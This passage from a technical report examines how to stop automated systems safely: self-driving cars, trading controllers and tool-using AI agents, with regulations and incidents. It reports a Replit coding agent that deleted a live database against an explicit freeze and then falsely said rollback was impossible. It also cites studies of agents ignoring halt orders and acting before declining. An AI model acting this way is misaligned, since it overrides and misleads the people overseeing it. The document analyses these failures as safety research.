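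The number of stopped cars alone doesn't show which of these was the cause, but an investigator could narrow it down from the logs. If all the cars stopped within the same few seconds, the likely trigger is a central service or command. If the stops spread from district to district, the mobile network is more likely, and if only cars with one software version stopped, the update is more likely. The logs should also show whether each car stopped because it detected a problem or because it lost the ability to drive. If the cars stopped because they detected a problem, the fallback worked as designed, but the design didn't allow for so many stopped cars. If they lost the ability to drive, the fallback itself depended on whatever failed.

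Whatever the trigger, the cars ended up stopped in live traffic. When 100 cars stop at once, the last one waits far longer for a recovery crew than a single stalled car would, as with the yard's twenty stopped trucks and one technician. A test of one car on a closed track would not reveal this, because the car would stop correctly and a technician would be next to it.

An operator can reduce the problem by installing each update on, say, 5% of the fleet and waiting a few days before updating the rest, so that a faulty update stops only those cars. This doesn't help when a server or network fails, so each car also needs to be able to finish a short manoeuvre and leave the lane without a connection.

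### Stopped cars that ran out of charge

Waymo's cars had trouble in San Francisco again in July 2026, when some ran out of charge while stuck in gridlock. Their fallback was to wait in the queue, as a human driver would, and for the first hours this was harmless. Once their batteries ran out, they could not move, so they would have stayed in the way even after the road ahead cleared.

The event belongs in the class of safe states that are limited in time. What used the energy is a separate question that matters for the repair. Even at a standstill, a driverless car draws power for its computers, sensors, and heating or cooling. For example, a car with 10 kWh left that draws 2.5 kW can stand for four hours. If it cuts its draw to 0.5 kW by shutting down everything except its lights and radio link, it can stand for 20 hours, but it can't move forward with the queue or make way for an ambulance.

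As with the drone flying home against the wind, a monitor has to act before the limit is near. If the longest jam the operator plans for lasts five hours, the car needs 12.5 kWh to sit through it, plus perhaps 1 kWh to reach a charger 5 km away, so it should not enter the congested district with less than 13.5 kWh. A low-battery warning inside the jam comes too late, because the car can no longer drive to a charger and a tow truck has to get through the same traffic.

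### An order of checks

*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues that a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions is needed to cope with the various ways a system can degrade in operation. The four events suggest which checks should come before any such ranking of places:

1. If the car may have touched a person, it stays where it is until someone has looked at the pictures or arrived at the scene.
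2. If it hasn't, the car checks whether it can still detect whatever is in its intended path. It leaves the lane only if it can.
3. If it has to stop in the lane, it picks a place where others can see it early, and avoids junctions, crossings and railway tracks.
4. Once stopped, it calculates how long it can remain there and requests help while there is still time for the help to arrive.

The first check is difficult to implement, because the Cruise car's software did not register that a person was involved. The check should therefore rely on cruder signals than recognising a pedestrian. A jolt, an unexplained bump under a wheel or a person who vanished from tracking a few seconds earlier would each be enough to hold the car. This rule also holds the car needlessly, for example after a pothole, which increases demand for remote help.

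The operator has to make some decisions because no single car has the information. It must choose how many cars to run in one district, given the remote workers and recovery crews available on a bad day, and how long a queue can get before it stops sending more cars in. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, and roads blocked by automated vehicles. They want developers, regulators and especially local officials to take part.

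### What the UN rules require

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, adopted the first international rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two matching texts, Regulation No. 185 and a global technical regulation, because countries approve vehicles in different ways. Countries that apply Regulation No. 185 recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, had asked for public comments on a draft to inform the US government's position.

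Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules should take effect in roughly a month, but the formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives a later date. Under the underlying treaty, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, and it enters into force the same day. The earliest date is therefore the end of January 2027.

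The rules contain few fixed tests. Japan's representative told the forum's March session that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to UN News, the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must keep reporting on its performance after the cars are on the road.

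GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises the performance requirements as setting out when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not which manoeuvre it must use or where it must stop. The entry concerns proposed wording for a guidance document, which can explain the rules but can't add obligations. Under the proposal, the car is expected to be fully stopped with its parking brake applied, perhaps with its hazard lights on. Examples of end states include stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking spot. A manufacturer may therefore propose any of these but has to justify the choice in its safety case.

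The draft rules distinguish features that need a person ready to take over (ADSF-1) from features that don't (ADSF-2). One passage let ADSF-2 features meet a lower standard when they stop. In *ADS guidance and interpretation*, dated 26 April 2026, SAE proposed correcting this passage so that both kinds must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving the design domain.

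A second comment from the same day, SAE's *ADS* (2026), concerned the reports manufacturers must make once cars are in use. They must report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed. SAE pointed out that the text required no report under this heading when a car reached the condition but in an unsafe place, or when it came into conflict with other traffic on the way. It added that the regulation didn't define an unsafe place to stop. SAE gave this as grounds for revising the wording on what manufacturers must report, and didn't call for additional reports in the summary of its proposal.

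For example, if a car stopped in a junction during the December power cut and its manufacturer counted that as a mitigated risk condition, the fallback officially succeeded, so the car generated no report of a failed fallback. The stop might still be reportable under other headings, particularly if there was a collision.

The forum changed the text before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs lists amendments to the requirements on fallback and data recording among the late changes, but none on reporting unsafe stops. In a separate list of the working group's documents, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the group had accepted three proposals for minor amendments since January, and SAE's comment on reporting isn't among them. This suggests the gap in reporting remained, though a manufacturer should check the reporting annex of the adopted text before relying on it.

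The regulation also addresses unreasonable disruption of traffic. Under British guidance on that clause, ordinary interactions such as waiting at a turn or slowing for a light don't breach it. Rows of stalled cars waiting an hour for a remote worker would be harder to defend. But according to the working group, the first version of the regulation doesn't cover remote assistance, so manufacturers, through their safety cases, and national authorities decide how many remote workers are needed per car.

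### Should there be a minimum standard for the stop?

SAE has remarked that nobody has defined an unsafe place to stop. Smith has proposed for years that J3016 include a minimum standard that any stop must meet before it counts as a minimal risk condition. In an essay for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, he divides the term into an attainable condition and an expected condition. The attainable condition is the best the car can do given all its limits, including those of its automated driving system. The expected condition is what the car should do given the limits of the road and the rest of the vehicle, but not those of the driving system.

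He illustrates the difference with three cars that all stop in an active travel lane:

| What happens | Could a working driving system have reached the shoulder? | Smith's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | No | The stop meets the expected condition |
| A blizzard or crash makes a narrow road impassable | No | The stop meets the expected condition |
| A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors | Yes | The stop is the best attainable, but the driving system has failed |

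This distinction leads to a minimum requirement. A car that can't complete its trip should stop outside any active travel lane unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it. A car with a poor backup power supply must therefore meet the same standard as a car with a good one. The third car should still stop in its lane because that is the safest option left. Smith counts this stop as a failure but doesn't think the car's designers necessarily deserve blame.

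Smith's main argument is that if a minimal risk condition is whatever stop a system can manage, every system that can stop reaches it. Reaching it without human help distinguishes level 4, so a system that simply brakes in its lane when its driver doesn't respond would qualify, although engineers have long used that behaviour as the typical example of level 3. Buyers and regulators could then no longer tell from the level whether a car needs a person to make it safe. Smith applied this argument to Waymo before the power cut, writing that level 3 is arguably the better classification if its cars pause in an active lane in a way that a human driver wouldn't. He added that he didn't know what the cars do while they wait for help.

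The end state could reasonably be left open, because the right place to stop varies with the road, the fault and the speed, as BSI's examples show. A fixed rule could also send a car with damaged sensors across traffic it can't detect. Smith's version largely avoids this danger because it sets a standard for judging the stop but doesn't require the car to attempt it.

The drafters also had a practical reason to leave out an explanation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the working group hadn't fully explored how fallback would differ between cars with and without a person ready to take over, so its experts recommended waiting until the next phase of work instead of speculating.

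Smith concedes that the driving system is hard to separate from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator might belong to either, and in a car designed without a steering wheel, nearly everything serves the driving system. A manufacturer could exploit this by classifying a part that fails often as belonging to the vehicle, which would excuse the stops it causes.

The Cruise crash is a harder test for the floor. On a reasonable reading, a person under the car counts as a feature of the surroundings that prevents it from moving, so the car was expected to stay in the lane. But the software did not detect that she was there, and a car built to clear the lane whenever it detects nothing preventing it would have pulled over, as this one did. The floor is therefore useful for judging stops afterwards, but in the car's own instructions, the rule about holding still after possible contact with a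 person has to take priority over it.

It would also make reporting easier. A car can record whether it stood in a travel lane and for how long, even if regulators disagree about which places are unsafe. If manufacturers had to report every fallback and every wait for remote help that left a car in an active lane for more than two minutes, along with the reason, the data would include stops that the software counted as successful. Analysts could then apply Smith's distinction to each report and separate stops caused by broken driveshafts from stops where the driving system had no way to reach the kerb.

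## Stopping a trading system that holds open positions

Switching off a trading controller ends its orders but leaves the firm's existing positions open. Unlike a stopped car, which stays where it is, those positions keep changing in value.

A trading controller reads prices and the firm's records. Its two main commands to an exchange are orders to buy or sell and cancellations of orders that haven't traded yet. Some controllers also set position limits, which cap how much the firm may hold. A firm that lets a learned controller raise these limits loses one of its best protections. A position is long if it gains when the price rises and short if it gains when the price falls.

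Under EU law, trading is algorithmic if a computer automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its price or size, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* explains that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, applies this definition even where humans intervene. On that reading, a language model that sets the size of each order falls under the rules even if a trader approves every order.

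The harm from a trading system is mostly financial, so Khlaaf's account of safety, which covers monetary assets, fits better than the definition of harm in IEC 61508. The firm can lose its capital, and its counterparties (the firms on the other side of its trades) lose money if it can't pay them. Other investors lose money if the firm's orders distort the price at which they buy or sell.

### Which failures are dangerous

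As with the truck's braking, the same failure can be harmless or ruinous depending on the situation.

| Failure | Safe, or detected in time | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The controller sends no orders | The firm holds nothing and misses a day's profit | The firm holds shares and needs to adjust its hedge, a second position that offsets their losses |
| It sends an order twice | The exchange rejects the duplicate | Both orders trade, and the position is twice the intended size |
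| It uses stale prices | The price feed freezes while the market is closed | The market has fallen 1%, and the controller keeps buying at the old price |
| Its position runs away | An automatic limit blocks further orders while the position is small | Nothing blocks the orders, and staff notice only when the position exceeds the firm's capital |
| Many firms act alike | They all pause briefly in a market with plenty of other buyers | They all sell, or all stop buying, while prices are falling |

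Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because one of its trading desks generated quotes from old test data, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against it, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had used the data in a disaster recovery test over a weekend, and the desk was still using it on Monday morning. Knight had no mechanism for checking whether its systems were relying on stale data. One way to check would have been to compare the prices with a second feed.

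### Holding the position or closing it

A firm with no orders in the market and no positions is in a safe state that lasts without any control, but that state is hard to reach. Cancelling orders takes a fraction of a second but leaves the firm's existing position exposed to price changes, while selling a large position pushes the price down.

Suppose a learned controller has bought $100 million of one company's shares when its monitor stops trusting it. The share has a daily volatility of 2%, meaning that its daily price changes have a standard deviation of 2%. About $1 billion of it trades in a 6.5-hour session, so selling the position would take an order equal to 10% of daily volume. Traders often estimate the effect of such an order with the square-root rule:

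I = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

I is the average fraction by which the price moves against the seller, σ is the daily volatility, Q is the size of the order and V is the daily volume. Y is a coefficient that traders fit to past orders, and here it is 1. I is therefore 0.02 × √0.1, or 0.63%, so closing the position costs about $0.63 million.

Holding the position costs nothing on average if the price is as likely to rise as to fall. The uncertainty grows with the square root of time. After t hours, the standard deviation of the gain or loss is

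$100 million × 0.02 × √(t/6.5)

which is about $0.78 million for one hour and $2 million for a full session.

The 0.63 is a cost that the firm should expect to pay, while the 0.78 is a standard deviation, which measures how widely the results spread, and about half of those results are profits. The fact that 0.63 is smaller therefore doesn't show that closing is better. The firm can compare the options by how much it would lose in a bad case, such as the loss it would exceed one time in 20. If the results follow a normal distribution, this loss is the expected cost plus 1.645 standard deviations.

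| Option | Expected cost ($ million) | Standard deviation ($ million) | Loss exceeded one time in 20 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close evenly over an hour | 0.63 | 0.45 | 1.38 |
| Hold for an hour, then a person decides to keep the position | 0 | 0.78 | 1.29 |
| Hold for a full session, then a person decides to keep it | 0 | 2.00 | 3.29 |
| Hold for an hour, then close over the next hour | 0.63 | 0.91 | 2.12 |

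Closing still carries some price risk because part of the position remains exposed during the hour. By the bad-case measure, holding is slightly better if a person can take over within about 68 minutes and may want to keep the position. If nobody can take over until the end of the session, closing is much better. If the firm will sell the shares anyway, waiting an hour just adds risk.

A hedge can be better than either. Suppose the share's price has a correlation of 0.8 with a share index. Selling $160 million of index futures, which are contracts that follow the index, would cut the standard deviation for one hour to $0.47 million. If the index has a daily volatility of 1% and the hedge is a thousandth of the daily volume in those futures, the hedge would cost about $0.05 million by the same rule. The bad case would fall to $0.82 million. However, hedging requires new orders, so the fallback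 needs its own connection to the exchange and its own record of what the firm holds.

In a stressed market, the cost of closing rises faster than the risk of holding. If volatility doubles and daily volume falls to a quarter, closing costs four times as much, about $2.5 million, while the standard deviation for an hour only doubles. A monitor is most likely to raise an alarm in unusual conditions like these, when an automatic rule to sell everything costs the most.

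The firm can make stopping easier by limiting the controller beforehand, as with the truck's speed limit. Halving the largest permitted position to $50 million would cut the cost of closing it by about 65%, to $0.22 million.

Cancelling every order can also increase the firm's exposure. Suppose the controller is buying $100 million of one share and selling $100 million of a similar one, so that a general market fall would do little damage. If someone cancels its orders when it has bought the full amount but sold only $60 million, the firm is left with $40 million unhedged.

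### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight's larger accident began with a software update. Its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, ran on eight servers, and a technician copied the new code to only seven. The SEC found that the new code reused a flag that had once activated a discontinued function. The eighth server still contained that function, which no longer counted the shares already traded, so the server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

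The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up $3.5 billion long in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion short in 74 others. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors bought and sold at distorted prices.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block any orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so a limit that blocked orders automatically would have stopped the router within about a second. Knight relied instead on people watching a screen that didn't show the limits and lagged when trading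 was heavy.

Knight also had no procedure for halting the router. While it was still trading, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers. This reactivated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. Restoring the previous version of the software, a common fallback, failed here because that version contained the fault.

When the orders stopped, Knight still held positions worth $6.65 billion in total. It lost over $460 million on them, or about 7% of their value. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle SEC charges. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which is described below.

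No learned controller was involved. A learned controller might fail in a way that is harder to notice, by building up the wrong position through thousands of orders that each look reasonable. A cap on the total position would still work, because it doesn't depend on why the controller sent the orders.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), but the commissions themselves took no view on it. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote the report's main findings and add their own analysis of the trading records.

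At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so it would sell faster when volume rose. This was a weakness because volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its earlier level, partly because fast traders were buying and reselling.

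The contract fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. High volume was therefore a poor guide to how much anyone could sell. The square-root rule has the same problem, because it would have predicted a smaller price impact as volume, V, rose.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades, according to the financial-education body IFM (2011). Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

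Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 p.m. levels. Many firms' automated systems had paused or withdrawn because prices were moving abnormally. Schapiro (2011), then chair of the SEC, called these responses rational for each firm but extremely disruptive in aggregate in *Remarks Before the Investment Company Institute's General Membership Meeting*. The SEC also called such programmed shutdowns "ad hoc circuit breakers".

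A firm that stops trading with no open positions has failed safely, judging by its own records. But when hundreds of firms do this at once, no buyers are left. Self-driving cars had a similar problem in San Francisco, where a queue for remote help left them immobilised across the city.

Accounts differ on the role of high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these firms didn't cause the crash but made it worse by selling ahead of slower traders. Schapiro stressed that the firms were net sellers during the decline, whereas the professional traders who filled a similar role in the sharp fall of May 1962 were net buyers. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, over fake orders that they said had contributed to the crash. The official findings describe programs that followed fixed instructions,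 not learned controllers.

### Who can stop the trading

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It requires US brokers to block orders before they reach an exchange if the orders exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or appear to be erroneous. With few exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself, even when a customer's computer generates the orders. The SEC gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

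The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed, so it wasn't enough on its own. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, reports that some firms still set limits that are unreasonable for their business, and that some still rely on several separate controls without considering their combined effect. For example, ten programs, each limited to $20 million, can together build a $200 million position without any of them breaking its limit.

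The main EU rule is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. It requires a firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. The firm also needs arrangements for managing its outstanding orders and positions, and it must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. Cancelling orders and dealing with positions are thus separate tasks under the regulation, and these provisions let the firm choose whether to hold or sell its positions.

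RTS 6 also requires a trading system to switch itself off after a strategy has traded a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of an event. Knight averaged about 7,400 trades and $12 million of new positions every five seconds, so an alert can't replace an automatic limit.

Trading venues have their own kill function under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017). Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone. After the flash crash, US exchanges began pausing trading in individual shares that moved 10% within five minutes. Schapiro reported that this threshold would have missed at least 98% of the disrupted trades on 6 May, and she supported proposed tighter limits, which the SEC approved in 2012. US exchanges now also halt the whole market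 for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, except late in the session. If it falls 20%, they close for the day.

| Mechanism | Who or what triggers it | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's pre-trade limit | The broker's software | New orders that break the limit | Positions, and orders already on the exchange |
| Firm's kill function | The firm | Its unexecuted orders | All its positions |
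| Trading venue's kill function | The venue, if a member can't delete its own orders and asks for help, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension by the venue or a regulator | The member's unexecuted orders | All the member's positions |
| Trading pause or circuit breaker | The exchange, when prices cross a threshold | Trades in one share, one contract or the whole market | Everyone's positions, which nobody can close there until trading resumes |

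None of these mechanisms closes a position, and some can prevent a firm from closing one. If a limit blocks all orders from a firm that has reached its maximum position, it also blocks the sales that would reduce the position. RTS 6 lets a firm submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers check the order and a designated person authorises it. This is slow in an emergency, so it is better if the limit can distinguish orders that reduce a position from orders that enlarge it.

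A firm's own stopping procedure could therefore run in this order:

1. Block every order that would enlarge the position, whichever program sends it.
2. Cancel the learned controller's waiting orders, except those that complete a hedge.
3. Compare the firm's record of its position with the exchange's records.
4. Hold, hedge or close the position, according to thresholds that the firm set in advance.

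The third step prevents a second accident. If the firm's records show $100 million of shares but it holds only $60 million, selling $100 million leaves it with a $40 million short position.

### Learned traders and correlated behaviour

Records of past prices can't show how the market would have responded to orders that nobody sent, so a trading controller trained on them may underestimate how far its own orders move the price. It may then build up positions that are more expensive to close than it predicts.

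Most public evidence on language models as traders comes from simulations. In 2025 the economist Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market in which language models traded. The models followed the strategies in their instructions, such as buying undervalued shares or following trends, and he warned that similar prompts could produce correlated behaviour. Also in 2025, two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, repeated classic herding experiments using language models. The models relied more on their own information than human subjects had, and so followed the crowd less, but instructions that guided them towards maximising profit could induce them to herd.

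Correlation can also arise without shared instructions. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji reported in 2025 that simulated traders using reinforcement learning came to trade less aggressively against one another without communicating, and earned more than they would have under competition. The experiments did not test what happens when a monitor stops the agents while they hold positions.

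A little evidence comes from a real-money contest that the start-up Nof1 ran in autumn 2025. Six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, and four lost money. The accounts were too small to move prices, and one run per model is too few to separate skill from luck.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that if many firms use similar models, they could take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. It also said a model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. Such a model could stay within every position limit, so its firm's monitor might detect nothing. ESMA (2026) included AI in its February briefing for national supervisors because of AI's extended use in algorithmic trading.

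The square-root rule can roughly estimate how much correlation adds to the cost of stopping. Suppose ten firms use the same model, and each holds the $100 million position from the earlier example. If one firm closes its position, it pays about $0.63 million. If the same alarm makes all ten close on the same day, they sell $1 billion, a full day's volume, and the price falls by about 2%, costing each firm about $2 million. A firm that tested its stopping procedure assuming no other firms were selling would have underestimated the cost by a factor of about three.

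Holding the positions avoids this cost, but no firm can tell from its own records how many others are about to sell. An exchange can pause trading for all of them at once, but only after prices have moved. A supervisor could act earlier by collecting each firm's stopping rules and positions and adding up the orders that a shared alarm would trigger.

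## Stopping software agents in open environments

Halting a software agent, a language model that acts through tools, leaves work half done, much as cancelling a trading system's orders leaves the firm's positions open. This can do harm even though no machine is moving when the agent stops, because the controlled system consists of bank accounts, databases and other people's inboxes, which keep changing without the agent.

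### An invoice agent halted after step three

Suppose the yard's office uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An invoice for €12,000 worth of tyres arrives, together with a letter giving the supplier's new bank details. The agent works through five steps:

1. It locks the invoice's record so that no other program can pay it.
2. It enters the new bank details in the supplier's record.
3. It pays €12,000 to the new account.
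4. It marks the invoice as paid and releases the lock.
5. It e-mails the supplier to explain what the payment covers.

Suppose a software agent processes an invoice in five steps, and someone halts it after the third. The payment has gone out, but the records still show the invoice as unpaid. The office can leave everything as it is, undo the first three steps, or finish the last two.

| Response | If the payment was correct and the server just needed a restart | If the letter was forged |
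|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Harmless until the lock expires at midnight, when the nightly payment run pays the invoice again | Keeps the evidence, but wastes time in which the bank might still stop the payment |
| Undo | Asks the supplier to return money that the office owes | Has the right aim, but succeeds only if the thief hasn't moved the money |
| Finish | Completes the records within seconds | Records a theft as a valid payment, so nobody may notice until the real supplier complains |

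No response is right in both cases, so the agent has no default safe state that a stop button could trigger regardless of why someone pressed it. Freezing comes closest, but the frozen invoice, like the truck in the unlit lane, is safe only for a limited time.

If the payment was correct, undoing only the steps inside the office's own systems is worse than freezing. A clean-up program might restore the old bank details and release the lock but be unable to recall the money. The invoice is then listed as unpaid and unlocked, so another program may pay it again within minutes.

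The halt may also come in the middle of step 3, before the bank confirms the payment. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message alone doesn't prove that a request had no effect. If ten payments a month end in a lost connection and half went through, an agent that retries all ten pays five invoices twice, while one that retries none leaves five suppliers unpaid. The agent can reuse the payment's reference number when it retries, but this prevents duplicates only if the bank's system checks the number, and the office can't add that check itself. Without it, someone has to search the bank's records before deciding whether to retry.

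### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

In classical planning theory, according to *POLAR* (2026), an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) applies the idea to agents and requires an inverse action a⁻¹ for each reversible action a:

exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id

Some actions a have an exact inverse a⁻¹, which returns the world to its state before a. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a later action can bring about an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no such action exists or the cost would be prohibitive. The paper also has a class for actions that change nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file. These need no repair after a halt.

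| Step | Class | How to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the invoice | Reversible | Release the lock |
| Change the bank details | Reversible until another program uses them | Restore the old details |
| Pay €12,000 | Reversible until the bank processes it, then compensable at best | Cancel it, or ask for a refund, which takes days and may fail |
| Mark the invoice as paid | Reversible until someone relies on it | Change the entry back |
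| E-mail the supplier | Compensable if the message is merely wrong, irreversible if it reveals a secret | Send a correction |

*Revisable by Design* derives a ratio from these classes and treats it as known before the task begins. That is difficult because an action's class can change, as the payment's does when the bank processes it. A general tool is even harder to classify. If a tool lets the agent run any command on the office's server, nobody can classify it until they see the command.

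Database engineers developed compensation for long processes. An ordinary database transaction is all or nothing, and it often locks the records it uses until it ends. That is impractical for business processes that take days, as *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) recounts. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long process into short transactions T and pairs each with a compensating transaction C. If the invoice agent's process fails after its third step, the full sequence is

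T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

The reverse order protects the office because the refund request comes first, while the lock still prevents a second payment. The bank details are restored next, and the lock is released last. The clean-up program in the earlier example went wrong because it skipped C₃ and carried on.

A saga also needs a record that survives the halt. In the design that *Janus* (2026) describes, the coordinator logs each entry before acting on it. A coordinator killed at any point resumes from the log and reaches the same state. The office can test such a claim by killing the agent before the first step, during each step and after each step, which makes 11 tests for a five-step task. Two such agents working on the same accounts give 121 combinations, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that undoing one agent's work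 may then require coordination with the others.

Testing each tool separately would miss these failures, because the payment and the bookkeeping both work and the problem is in how they interact. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems, and found 105 on behaviour but only 14 on whether a system stays valid over time.

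Compensation can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* stresses that it is a separate operation with its own permissions, dependencies and failures. *RAC* criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to find the compensating operation and its inputs. That is a poor arrangement if the office halted the agent because it no longer trusted the model. Many designs have no rollback mechanism at all. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found one in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed on long-running agents.

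### The Replit database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. It still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible, but he tried Replit's rollback feature and it restored the data.

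Without the platform's saved copies, the deletion would have been irreversible. Whether an action can be reversed therefore depends on equipment outside the agent, and the agent's own account of what it can undo is poor evidence. Even a good copy may not restore everything. If customers had been entering orders all day, restoring the morning's copy would have erased those orders, and staff would have had to enter them again.

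The code freeze existed only as an instruction to the model, and the platform didn't block changes to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

### Do agents stop when someone asks?

Tests suggest that agents do not reliably stop when told to. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) had agents run a harmless health check on a server, reporting its disk space, memory, load and busiest programs. The agents were ordered to halt after their first or second command. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, stopped in none of 40 trials and ran about 2.5 more commands on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials with the same setup.

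The OpenAI models acknowledged the order in all 20 trials where it arrived as a message in the conversation, and in none of the 20 where it appeared in a command's output. Ignoring text in a command's output is sometimes sensible, since otherwise anyone who could write to a file on the server could halt the agent. But this doesn't justify carrying on in the trials where the models had acknowledged the order.

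Munirathinam also had the server post notices when agents connected. Four of the five models withdrew in 55% to 100% of trials when the notice asked them to. Notices asking agents to proceed cautiously and limit their activity had no measurable effect. In 100 trials, no agent passed a warning on to its operator.

A program around the model that ended the run when it detected the halt signal stopped all 120 runs, across six models. On the same task, the models stopped by themselves in 23% of runs. The 120 successes show with 95% confidence only that the program fails in fewer than about one in 40 runs, but it follows fixed rules, so an inspector can also check its code. The study has a single author. Its task was a health check, which leaves nothing half done when stopped, so the study can't show whether a halt is safe in the middle of a payment.

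An agent may also fail to act on its own judgment that it should stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied small models searching for answers in a source that kept failing. When the researchers raised the action limit they gave the models from 8 to 16, the models typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many calls to the failing source but succeeded no more often. One model stopped earlier when it was allowed to answer without evidence, but whether it stopped didn't depend on the evidence. A stopping rule enforced from outside again gave consistent results, stopping the models at the same point under both limits.

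Sometimes an agent should ask before it starts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should act in one task of each pair. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, means it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Each model attempted each task only once, and newer models have since appeared.

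In the most worrying failures that Liu and colleagues describe, agents act first and decline afterwards. Agents told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat and then reported the problem. The invoice agent would make the same mistake if it paid the €12,000 before comparing the letter with the supplier's earlier correspondence.

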